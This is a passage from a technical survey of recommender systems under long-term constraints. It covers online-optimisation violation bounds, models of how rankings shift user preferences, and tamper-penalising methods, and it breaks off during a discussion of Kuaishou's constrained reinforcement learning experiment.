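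Another option is to keep the demanding benchmark but guarantee only part of its reward. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) guarantees a fraction ρ/(1+ρ), where ρ (rho) measures how much slack the constraints leave. If ρ is 0.25, the guarantee is 20% of the benchmark's reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still describes this fraction as the state of the art when both rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily.

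Low regret against a weak benchmark is a weaker guarantee than it seems. In the earlier example of alternating requests, the best plan within the cap gained 25 points. A fixed action that keeps to the schedule in every round shows a sad video with probability one half and gains only 15. An algorithm could have no regret against this fixed action and still gain 10 points less than the best plan.

### The primal-dual algorithm

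In *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011), Mahdavi, Jin and Yang wanted to make online optimisation faster. Standard methods correct every action until it satisfies all the constraints, which can take a lot of computation. Their method lets individual actions break the constraints as long as the constraints hold in total over all rounds. In their setting, the constraints are fixed and known in advance, and only the rewards are unknown.

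They first showed that a fixed penalty for violations is not enough. Whatever its size, some sequence makes either the regret or the violation grow in proportion to T. Their algorithm therefore adjusts two things together: the action x, called the primal variable, and the multiplier λ, called the dual variable. Both start at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Use the action xₜ and observe the reward.
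2. Find the direction in which the reward minus λₜ times the constraint value rises fastest.
3. Move the action a small step η (eta) in that direction, and pull it back if it leaves a simple outer boundary.
4. Add η × (g(xₜ) − δηλₜ) to the multiplier, and set it to zero if the result is negative.

The last step resembles the stationary controller's update, except that the term δηλₜ subtracts an amount proportional to the multiplier. If η is 0.1, δ is 1 and λ is 2, a breach of 0.3 raises the multiplier by 0.01 instead of 0.03. This subtraction keeps the multiplier from growing so large that the actions become unstable, as the violation cost φ does in the controllers.

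With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the regret is at most a constant times √T and the violation at most a constant times T^(3/4). The weaker exponent for the violation, V, comes from an inequality in the proof, which up to constants is

regret + V²/√T ≤ √T.

An algorithm can earn more than the benchmark by breaking the constraint, so its regret may be negative, as low as about −T. V² can then be as large as T × √T, so V can reach about T^(3/4).

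Aiming for a slightly stricter limit brings the violation down to zero but raises the regret to the order of T^(3/4). For linear constraints, such as a cap on a share of exposure, a different algorithm in the same paper keeps both regret and violation to the order of T^(2/3).

### From exponents to breaches

The exponents greatly affect how many breaches each bound allows. The table shows the number for each bound, assuming every constant is 1 and each breach counts as one unit.

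| Violation bound | 100 rankings | 10,000 rankings | 1,000,000 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 32 (32%) | 1,000 (10%) | 31,623 (3.2%) |
| √T × log T | 46 (46%) | 921 (9.2%) | 13,816 (1.4%) |
| T^(2/3) | 22 (22%) | 464 (4.6%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| √T | 10 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| T^(1/3) | 5 (5%) | 22 (0.2%) | 100 (0.01%) |

Guarantees are therefore weakest for one user over a short window, which is where a cap on harmful content matters most. For someone who opens an app 100 times a week and has a cap of 30 sad videos, a √T bound allows 40 and a T^(3/4) bound allows 62. A cap on all users' combined exposure over millions of rankings would hold almost exactly. These bounds describe the worst case. On a steady stream of requests, the stationary controller exceeded its cap by only two videos, regardless of the window's length.

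Researchers have improved the bounds a great deal since 2011. For fixed, known constraints, *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and O(1) Constraint Violations* (2016) achieved the bounds in its title. O(√T) means that regret grows no faster than a constant times √T, and O(1) means that total constraint violations stay below a constant.

Constraints that change from round to round are harder to handle, but they are closer to a feed in which every request brings new candidates. By 2017 there was a √T bound on both regret and total violation, but it relied on Slater's condition, which requires some action that meets the constraint with room to spare. Yu and colleagues point out, for random constraints, that the bound gets worse as this margin shrinks. With a margin of 0.1, a bound of 100 breaches becomes 1,000. There may be no margin at all for a user whose candidate videos are nearly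 all borderline. Yu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need Slater's condition, and it achieves √T regret and a violation of √T × log T.

For arbitrary constraints, many researchers believed that no algorithm could get violation below √T while keeping regret at √T, except in one-dimensional problems. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) disproved this for problems with two adjustable quantities, where a simple existing algorithm has a violation of at most about T^(1/3). However, the bound has a factor of 4, so in the simplest case it allows 86 breaches in 10,000 rankings, only slightly fewer than √T, which is 100.

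The same algorithm keeps the violation to the order of √T with any number of quantities. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) shows that its worst case can't be much better when there are many of them. With two quantities the violation can reach the order of T^(1/4), and the exponent approaches one half as the number of quantities grows. A feed with separate limits for dozens of topics would have an exponent close to one half.

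A platform cannot predict how often a person will open the app, a problem the controllers left open. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) addresses it with a violation bound of about √t that holds at every moment t and does not require knowing the length of the window in advance.

The other problem is mislabelled content. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, assumes that the algorithm receives each constraint value with a random error. The bound covers the largest overspend over any run of consecutive rounds, so low values early in the week cannot offset a later burst. If the true values alternate between −1 and +1 over T rounds, the final total is 0, the largest overspend is 1, and the sum of the breaches alone is T/2.

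Aggarwal's algorithm has √T regret over T rounds and exceeds the total limit by about √(T log T), or roughly 300 in 10,000 rounds. No algorithm with √T regret can improve on that order. If every breach is counted separately and the distribution of the errors is unknown, no algorithm can keep both the count and the regret growing more slowly than T. A platform with an imperfect classifier could therefore guarantee that the total is approximately correct, provided the classifier's errors average zero, but not that few rankings break the limit.

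### Limits on the mix of content

*An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018) studies recommenders that use bandits, algorithms that learn only from the response to the item they have just shown. An ordinary bandit ends up showing a user almost nothing but the group of content with the highest expected reward. Celis and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of showing each group at every step. If every article leans either Republican or Democratic, and neither group may exceed 75%, a Republican reader gets at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles.

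Regret relative to the best policy within the limits grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that logarithm is about 9, before constants. The constants become very large when the two best ways of meeting the limits are almost equally good. In tests on artificial data, applying a version of the 80% rule often used in legal rulings on discrimination reduced revenue by less than 5%.

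Violations of such limits never accumulate, because every step obeys them. But like any limit on single rankings, they do not cap a heavy user's total across many rankings. They also do not determine who should set their values. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) calls this an important open problem and notes that asking users may not always be feasible or desirable.

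### One set of predictions for many users' limits

If users set their own limits, a platform might have to run a separate learning algorithm for each of them. *Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2026) shows how a single set of predictions can serve everyone. Omniprediction means making forecasts that people with different goals can all act on. In a feed, the forecast might cover how engaging and how distressing the day's videos on each topic will be. Each user would have a software agent with that user's goals and limits.

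The agent treats the forecast as correct and picks the best remaining action. Once the real outcome is known, it permanently drops every action that would have broken one of its limits. Each action can therefore cause at most one breach, so the total violation never exceeds the number of actions, however long the agent runs. An agent that chooses among 20 feed settings would exceed a limit at most 20 times. Its regret grows roughly as the number of actions times √T.

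The forecasts need only have little bias on average over the rounds in which a given agent picks a given action. To achieve this, the forecaster must have every agent's goals and limits, which for some users would reveal an eating disorder or another illness. The forecasting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, but the computing time grows in proportion to the number itself.

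Both guarantees depend on a short list of actions. If every possible ordering of 20 videos counted as a separate action, a limit of one breach per action would have no practical effect. Dropping a setting permanently after one breach is also severe, and the benchmark includes only settings that never breach. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025), a preprint, gives a gentler version that drops an action only when its accumulated violation passes a threshold. Its bound on total violation is proportional to √T, where T is the number of rankings a user has seen, but the constants are large. For a million users with 20 settings and one limit each, at 95% confidence, the formula allows an average of more than one full breach per ranking until a user has seen about 205,000 rankings, which would take 37 years for someone who opens the app 15 times a day.

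The method can also give separate guarantees for chosen subsets of rounds, such as rankings after midnight. A setting that causes trouble only at night could then stay available during the day. The bound allows more violation as the number of subsets grows.

### When rankings change what comes next

Like the controllers, many of these results assume that past rankings don't affect which users arrive or how they respond. For example, the bandit limits of Celis and colleagues have a regret bound only if users and their responses follow a fixed distribution. Manipulation breaks this assumption because it works by changing the user.

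Bounds for arbitrary sequences let each outcome depend on everything that happened before, but they still have the problem because regret is calculated from the outcomes that actually occurred. Aggarwal states that the comparison leaves out what would have followed if the algorithm had acted differently.

Suppose a user at first gives calm and sad videos 0.7 points of engagement each. After many sad videos, the user enjoys everything less and gives sad videos 0.6 and calm ones 0.4. A platform that shows only sad videos then has no regret, because sad videos scored at least as well as calm ones in every ranking. Yet if it had shown only calm videos from the start, it would have earned 0.7 per ranking, about 1,000 points more over 10,000 rankings.

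The violation bound is more robust because it is based on what the platform actually showed. Aggarwal's bound holds even if the rewards and constraints depend on past actions, provided that some fixed action would have met the constraint in every round. A cap can therefore hold while the ranking changes the user, but the platform is no longer assured of having found a nearly optimal way to meet the cap.

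Some models include the effects of past rankings on creators. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), by Mladenov and colleagues, assumes that creators leave if they get too little engagement. Always showing each user the best immediate match then drives many creators away and leaves users worse off in the long run. In the paper's experiments, choosing matches under a constraint that keeps enough creators viable improved user welfare.

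*Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) studies a harder case, in which the platform must also learn what users like as it goes. In one example, half the users want only creator 1 and half want only creator 2. Creator 2 needs 60 views in every 100 to stay, but would get only about 50 if every user saw the creator they want. Creator 2 would then soon leave, and the platform would satisfy only half its users from then on. If the platform instead shows creator 2 to a fifth of the users who want creator 1, both creators stay and 90% of users get what they want. But if only a tenth of users want creator 2, keeping that creator would lower the share of satisfied users from 90% to 50%.

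A platform that always keeps every creator, or never helps any, has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, in some cases. Ben-Porat and Torkan's learning algorithm keeps regret to about T^(2/3), which they proved is nearly the best possible. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 464 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for a √T bound. The result requires creators to reveal how much exposure they need, because regret proportional to T is otherwise unavoidable. It also assumes that users arrive from a fixed distribution and have fixed tastes.

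A constrained Markov decision process drops that last assumption. It is a model of repeated decisions in which actions change the future state and total costs must stay within limits. The state s might describe a user's tastes and mood, and the next state depends on both the current one and the ranking a. With a reward r, a cost c and a limit C, the task is to

maximise E[Σr(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σc(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ C,

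where E stands for the expected value. The Lagrangian form moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier:

E[Σ(r(sₜ, aₜ) − λc(sₜ, aₜ))] + λC.

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost lowers the reward by λ. The algorithm improves its policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the expected cost is above C and lowers it otherwise. The video app Kuaishou has used this type of constrained learning.

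This realism requires the platform to learn how its rankings change people, which makes user tampering possible. Suppose a user sees one video in each of 100 sessions. A calm user yields 1 point of engagement per session and a hooked user yields 2. An extreme video earns no extra points when it is shown, but it has a 10% chance of permanently hooking a calm user. A system that maximizes only immediate engagement gains nothing by showing it. For a system that plans ahead, showing an extreme video in the first session adds an expected 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points of later engagement, so only a penalty above 9.9 points would rule it out.

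Limiting extreme videos to an average of ten per user would not help at all, because the platform could show them to each user until that user was hooked, which takes slightly fewer than ten on average. About 4% of users would see more than 30. A strict cap of ten per user would do better, but 65% of users would still become hooked, because the system would use the whole allowance at the start, when hooking someone benefits the platform most. Limiting the number of hooked users would target the harm directly, but the platform would first need to estimate what each person would have wanted without the extreme videos.

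## Models in which the ranking changes the user

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so researchers who study how they shift mostly build models. They specify a rule for how recommendations change what a user likes, combine it with a ranking algorithm, and calculate or simulate what happens. The models differ in their assumptions about how people change, and sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about which limits help.

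### Longer horizons and user tampering

The longer a system's horizon, the more it can gain by changing its users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formalizes this argument with a causal diagram. A recommendation influences the user's hidden interests, which influence later clicks, which determine the system's reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward through this path. A system "exploits" tampering if its trained policy differs, in at least one situation, from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests.

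In one simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, an assumption based on research by Christopher Bail and others. Each of these posts multiplies the user's chance of clicking a post from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%.

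Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3 now, but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 40% to 44%. Eight left-wing posts then make up the loss. Thirty left-wing posts in a row would yield 12 expected clicks, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would yield about 18. A system that maximizes only the next click would never show this user the right-wing posts.

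Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Q-learning, on five types of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the algorithm showed them what they already liked.

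The tampering gained surprisingly little, since a crude rule that showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy although a safer one earned almost as much reward. The small gain also suggests that a platform could sometimes forbid tampering with little loss of reward. But polarisation was the only way to change users in the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how often real systems would find such an opportunity.

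### Safe shifts

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms forecast how a new ranking policy would change users before launching it. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history of items shown and items chosen. The platform has no record of preferences to check this estimate against, so a fixed formula converts it into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match real choices. To make a forecast, the software uses the new policy to pick the next items, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

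The forecast then needs a baseline, ideally how preferences would develop if the user could see and take in all the available content. Carroll and colleagues use two rough substitutes, which they call safe shifts. One keeps the user's initial preferences, and the other, "natural preference shifts", is how preferences would change if the recommender picked items at random.

To measure the distance from a baseline, let eₜ be the value of the item chosen in round t under the user's actual preferences, and bₜ its value under the baseline preferences. The distance is

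D = Σ(eₜ − bₜ).

If a user now values a gambling video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 without the recommender's influence, watching it adds 0.7 to D. The penalised system maximises engagement minus a multiple of each distance.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Most users start near 130 degrees. They become more predictable near 80 degrees and especially near 270 degrees, so a system can gain engagement by moving them there. The table gives totals over ten rounds, with the shifts calculated from the scores in the paper.

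| System | Engagement | Shift from initial preferences | Shift from natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Planning ahead roughly doubled the shift in users' tastes, and the penalty removed most of that shift. Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, because the short-horizon system also moved users, although it had no incentive to plan for their future tastes. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement from the penalty "slight", but for the long-horizon system it was 30%. This left that system with less engagement than the short-horizon system had without a penalty, and few platforms would accept such a loss voluntarily.

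The main objection is that choosing a baseline is a value judgement. If the baseline is the user's initial preferences, someone who discovers a love of jazz through the feed counts as harmed. A random feed is not neutral either, because it reflects whatever creators upload. If most uploads are sensational, the "natural" user drifts towards sensational content, and a recommender that resists this drift is penalised. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem with rewarding a system according to a model of the user's original tastes. A user who independently became interested in politics would keep getting a feed based on their old tastes.

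Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines would wrongly flag some good changes, and treat a large distance from a baseline as a reason to investigate. They also point out that ordinary engagement ranking involves its own value judgement, since it doesn't penalize any change in preferences. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open who should choose the baseline. A platform that chose its own could pick one that made its current ranking look safe.

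### From a penalty to a budget

Because D is a sum over time, the penalty converts easily into a long-term constraint:

maximise Σeₜ subject to Σ(eₜ − bₜ) ≤ B,

where B is the total shift allowed in the window. With a multiplier λ, the objective becomes

Σ[(1 − λ)eₜ + λbₜ] + λB.

When λ is 0, the system maximises engagement under whatever preferences the user develops, and when λ is 1, it maximises only what the user would have valued under the baseline. Carroll and colleagues weighted engagement and the item's value under each of the two baselines equally, which is equivalent to a fixed multiplier of one third on each distance.

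A designer who fixes the penalty weight has to accept whatever shift results. A budget lets the designer set the largest acceptable shift, and the algorithm adjusts the weight to stay within it. In the table, a budget of 4 for the shift from natural preferences would exclude only the long-horizon system without a penalty. A budget of 1 would exclude every system except the long-horizon system with a penalty.

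This constraint is harder to enforce than a cap on sad videos. Today's ranking affects the size of later shifts, so the platform would need a model such as a constrained Markov decision process. The terms of the sum can also be negative, as one total in the table is, so a period when the feed suits the user's old tastes could offset a period of heavy influence. Counting only the positive terms would prevent this. The budget should also apply to each user, not just to the average across users.

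Estimation error is a more serious problem. Carroll and colleagues also scored the systems with the learned model of users, as a real platform would have to. For the long-horizon system without a penalty, the estimated shift from natural preferences was 3.5, but the true shift was 8.6. The most manipulative system in the experiment would therefore have met a budget of 4. The estimates still ranked the systems in the right order, so they may be more useful for comparing systems than for enforcing a numerical limit.

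### Sessions that users regret

Engagement can rise while welfare falls even if nobody's tastes change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with two conflicting sets of preferences. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the current item. "System 2" thinks ahead, and its preferences define the user's welfare.

Each item is worth v on average to system 2 and takes time that would otherwise be worth W. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the user gets nothing more from the session but can leave only when system 1 is not drawn in. System 1 keeps the user watching with probability p after each item, a quality that the paper calls moreishness, as with potato chips. The expected session length and welfare are

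length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula comes from items the user watches after wanting to stop. If expected welfare is negative, system 2 avoids the app altogether. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants to watch five items on average, and the results are as follows.

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
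| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | About 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, sessions would triple in length before the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where welfare reaches zero. This happens even when the platform wants its users to be happy, if it treats session length as a sign of happiness. Better content also lengthens sessions, and the platform cannot tell the two causes apart from session data alone.

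The next table uses the same assumptions to show what different limits would do to a very moreish feed (p = 0.9) and to one with no such pull (p = 0). A break is an item with no value and no pull that leaves system 2's interest unchanged. The content cap replaces half of the moreish items with equally valuable items that have p = 0.3.

| Rule | Welfare, moreish feed | Welfare, feed without pull |
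|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Session ends after 7 items | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| One item in ten is a break | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| Cap on moreish items | 8.5 | 10.0 |

Seven items is the best hard limit for the moreish feed, but it cuts off people who are still enjoying themselves. Breaks do less damage to the other feed because people who want to continue can do so. The content cap works best because it reduces the pull of the feed. Halving the moreish items removes most of the unwanted viewing. However, the cap requires the platform to know which items are moreish and to have good substitutes. If the substitutes were worth 2 instead of 3, welfare under the cap would be 6.0, only slightly better than with the hard limit.

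Banning moreish items could also be a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as a gripping documentary might. If v rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1, welfare peaks at a p of about 0.55, where it is 11.5 instead of 10.

A platform could find out which kind of feed it has by asking users after each session how worthwhile it was. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming, and the session length at which satisfaction peaks is a rough guide to where to set a limit. The model assumes that users can predict their average welfare and stay away when it is negative. Users who cannot do this would keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off, so a limit would be worth more than the table shows.

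### When permitted items lead to harmful ones

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a platform that never recommends harmful content. Users either click something in the feed or look for something elsewhere, where some of the content is harmful. The probability of harm is

(1 − probability of a click) × harmful share of choices made elsewhere.

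If users' tastes are fixed, the share of non-clicks that lead to harm is fixed too. If that share is 10%, raising the click probability from 60% to 70% cuts the probability of harm from 4% to 3%. The ranking with the highest click probability is therefore also the safest, and Chee and colleagues proved that penalizing harm, however heavily, doesn't change the best ranking.

The result no longer holds when tastes move towards whatever the user consumes. A violent but permitted film might raise the click probability to 70% while doubling the harmful share to 20%, and the probability of harm would then be 6%. Alternating between finding the best ranking for the current tastes and updating the tastes can fail arbitrarily badly, because each ranking step treats tastes as fixed, so the penalty again has no effect. Chee and colleagues instead calculate how a small change in the ranking would alter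 the user's long-run tastes, and use this to improve the ranking.

A test of the method used tastes estimated from film ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parents' guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence. Compared with ranking by each user's original tastes, the method reduced the long-run probability of choosing a harmful film by about 15% to 31% across five genres, and clicks rose in all five. For science fiction, harmful choices fell from 5.4% to 3.7%, while the click rate rose from 75% to 81%.

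Engagement and safety do not conflict in this model largely because every click in the feed is assumed to be safe and to keep the user away from harm elsewhere. They could conflict much more on a platform whose own feed contains harmful items. Still, the model shows why a cap on labelled content can be insufficient. The feed already meets a cap of zero on harmful items, yet it can push users towards such items elsewhere. A useful cap would have to cover the permitted items that shift users' tastes in a harmful direction, and the platform would first have to identify those items.

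Rankings can also change the posts that compete for attention. Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms*, model posts that attract more shares when they rank higher, so that an early mistake gathers momentum. Their method minimises

long-term cost + κ × departure from the original ranking policy,

where κ (kappa) is the price of changing the platform's usual rankings. The ideal solution samples sequences of rankings from the original policy and gives each a weight of exp(−cost/κ). If two sequences are equally likely and have costs of 0.1 and 0.4, a κ of 0.1 reduces the share of the costlier one from 50% to about 5%. The same formula can enforce a cap on the expected cost: 1/κ then acts as the multiplier, and the platform lowers κ until the cap holds.

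In simulations with four posts and 20 rounds, this planning kept more misinformation out of the top position than a rule that simply marked down risky posts, at the same level of agreement with the original ranking. Tabibian and colleagues found a similar advantage for a more practical version on 68,016 comments from Reddit's politics forum, where it reduced uncivil and unreliable comments at the top. Because the comments were historical, a new ranking could not change what anyone wrote next, so the Reddit test supports the method as a way to reorder comments but does not test its effect on behaviour.

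### Diversity can help or hurt

A minimum share of diverse content is a common proposal against polarisation. The 2026 tutorial by De Pasquale and colleagues gives a simple model in which it works. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r pulls it closer:

new x = (1 − α)x + αr,

where α (alpha) sets how strongly the feed influences the user. An engagement-driven feed recommends 1 to everyone above 0.5 and 0 to everyone else. Two groups that start just above and just below 0.5 then drift to opposite extremes.

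If the feed instead picks a random position with probability ε (epsilon), opinions don't reach the extremes. For a user whose opinion stays above 0.5, the long-run average is 1 − ε/2. Making 20% of the content random lowers that average only from 1.0 to 0.9, and lowering it to 0.7 would take 60%. In simulations with 100 users over 30 rounds, more diversity steadily reduced both polarisation and engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that an exposure minimum would reduce engagement less than random picks, because the ranking could choose opposing items that suit the user in other ways.

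In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the same minimum would backfire, because opposing posts make partisans more extreme. With the factor of 1.1 used earlier, requiring six right-wing posts in 30 would raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing posts from 40% to 71%. A cap of three opposing posts would hold it to 53%. So whether a platform should set a minimum or a maximum depends on how people react to opposing views, which the optimisation takes as given.

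Both models also leave out the influence users have on one another. De Pasquale and colleagues note that, because of this influence, diversifying each person's feed may do little if they mostly talk to like-minded friends. People may also engage with posts because they find them offensive, which would contradict the tutorial's assumption that agreement drives engagement.

### How strict a limit should be

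The effect of a strict limit depends on what users do when the platform withholds a recommendation. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) studied this with simulated leisure trips. A recommender suggests places such as restaurants and parks, and a trip's welfare is the enjoyment minus the cost of travel. A welfare filter removes suggestions that seem too likely to leave the user worse off. If none remain, the user chooses without a recommendation.

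If a share s of recommendation opportunities still produces a suggestion, average welfare is

s × (welfare from suggestions) + (1 − s) × (welfare from the user's own choices).

A stricter filter improves the suggestions that remain but lowers s. Suppose users get a welfare of 0.05 from their own choices. A loose filter that passes suggestions 80% of the time, with an average welfare of 0.2, yields 0.17 overall. A moderate filter that passes them 40% of the time, with an average of 0.4, yields 0.19. A strict filter that passes them 10% of the time, with an average of 0.6, yields about 0.11. Uğurel and Yabe proved that, under certain assumptions, a single intermediate strictness is best.

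The simulation followed 250 artificial travellers for 60 days and measured their welfare on the last day. Average welfare per trip was 0.05 without recommendations, 0.09 with an ordinary recommender and 0.24 with the best filter. An ideal recommender with perfect knowledge of preferences reached 0.38, so the filter achieved about half of the possible improvement over the ordinary recommender. The share of travellers whom recommendations left worse off fell from 39.7% to 31.3%. One type of filter recommended a trip only if the chance of a net benefit exceeded a threshold. It did best at thresholds of 30% and 60%, and at 90% it withheld every recommendation. The proof implies that welfare has only one peak as the threshold changes, so the dip between 30% and 60% may be noise from averaging just five runs.

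The filter evaluates each suggestion separately, so it isn't a long-term constraint, and a trip across town takes more effort than a swipe. The reasoning about strictness still applies to caps. A tight cap does little damage if the capped user turns to a book, but if the user searches for the same content on a site with weaker safeguards, as in the model by Chee and colleagues, it could increase harm.

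### Limiting exposure or limiting the shift

An exposure cap uses quantities that a platform already records. An auditor with access to the logs and labels can check it, and it doesn't require a theory of what the user would otherwise have become. However, the same exposure can have very different effects. Ten extreme videos may get one person hooked but have no effect on another, and the content that changes tastes may fall outside the capped category.

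A budget for preference shift limits the shift itself, so it would cover ways of changing preferences that nobody had thought to label. But it depends on estimates of both the user's present tastes and the tastes the user might have developed but didn't. The large underestimate in Carroll and colleagues' experiment occurred in a small simulation, even though the researchers had supplied the correct formula for how preferences lead to choices. Errors on a real platform could be larger. The budget would also be hard for a regulator to enforce, because the platform would control the data and the model behind the estimates.

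It is probably more practical to enforce caps on exposure and use estimated shifts to decide what to cap and how tightly. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a similar system, in which a fast controller meets exposure targets in each ranking and a slower process revises them. An error in the estimated shift would then lead to a badly chosen cap, which people could notice and correct, while the exposure count used for enforcement would remain reliable.

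### What simulations cannot show

A single simulated counterexample can refute a general claim, such as that longer sessions always mean happier users or that a penalty for harm always makes a ranking safer. But simulations cannot establish how often real feeds manipulate people, because the researchers decide in advance whether and how recommendations change the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they designed their setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

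The effect sizes do not carry over either. The 30% loss of engagement depends on assumptions about where the simulated users started and how predictable they became. Most of the models also leave out creators who adapt to a cap, classifiers that miss harmful items, and users who split their time between several apps.

Time in these models is especially hard to convert into real time. Chee and colleagues evaluate tastes after they have settled, which might take a week of real use or several years. A weekly cap makes sense if tastes respond within days and recover just as quickly, but a slow and lasting drift could continue for months while every weekly total stayed within its limit. Measuring how fast tastes change requires experiments that vary what real people see and follow them long enough to detect a change in what they want.

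## Experiments platforms ran on their own ranking

Platforms can run ranking experiments more easily than anyone else because they can randomly assign millions of users to different rankings and record what each group does in the app. Kuaishou and YouTube have tested constrained ranking this way. Other platform experiments involve no formal constraint but show how users and learning systems respond when a platform tries to give up some engagement.

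### Kuaishou: more watch time without losing shares

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) tried to maximise watch time while keeping shares, downloads and comments above minimum levels, a problem they modelled as a constrained Markov decision process. They gave watch time priority because it reflects attention, which companies compete for. They wrote that the other responses "could be sacrificed mildly".

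The standard method adds the responses together, using multipliers as weights, and trains one model to predict the total. It worked poorly here. Every view produces a watch time, but dozens of views may go by without a share, so watch time drowns out everything else. The Kuaishou team therefore gave each kind of response its own predictive model and split the training into two stages. In stage one, the system learns a policy that maximises interactions alone. In stage two, it learns a policy that maximises watch time but stays close to the stage-one policy. The ideal result weights videos much as Tabibian and colleagues weighted sequences of rankings, showing video a with a probability proportional to

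p(a) × exp(A(a)/λ),

where p(a) is the probability that the stage-one policy would show the video, A(a) is the extra watch time it should bring compared with the average choice, and λ is the multiplier. Suppose the stage-one policy shows a shareable video 80% of the time and a gripping one 20% of the time, and the gripping one brings one more unit of watch time. With a λ of 10, the gripping video's share rises only to 22%. With a λ of 1 it rises to 40%, and with a λ of 0.5 to 65%.

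In the live test, 80% of users kept the existing ranking model, and four groups, each with 5% of users, got different new models. The new models trained for a couple of days, then the team froze them and compared the results within one day.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for the weighted sum | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Separate models, fixed multiplier | +0.28% | −1.08% | −0.52% | −0.77% |
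| Interactions only (stage one) | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.34% | +3.32% | +1.79% | −0.62% |

Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, report that the two-stage method increased watch time slightly more, by 0.38%. Two of their comparison rows repeat the 2022 figures exactly, so the result probably does not come from a separate test. Kuaishou has since used the method for all its users.

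The method did what its designers wanted, but the constraint was loose. Comments fell, although they were among the responses the system was meant to protect. The drop may be noise, since the team counts only changes of about 1% in interactions as statistically significant. But nothing in the live system would have stopped a real drop, because the multiplier stayed fixed and no controller compared a running total with a target. Cai and colleagues note, when describing one of the comparison methods, that the right constraint level was hard to specify in practice.

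The horizon was also short, since "long term" meant the rest of a session rather than weeks or months. Watch time lost 5% of its weight with each further video, so a minute watched 14 videos later counted for less than half. Interactions counted only if they followed immediately, and the calculation ended when the user closed the app.

The technique alone doesn't protect users, because the goal and the constraints are all forms of engagement. A frightening rumour that people watch to the end and send to their friends does well on both. The closest thing to a test of protection used recorded data in which users pressed a dislike button about once in 2,100 views. The table shows estimated results for the 150 most-viewed videos, relative to a policy that imitated the recorded rankings.

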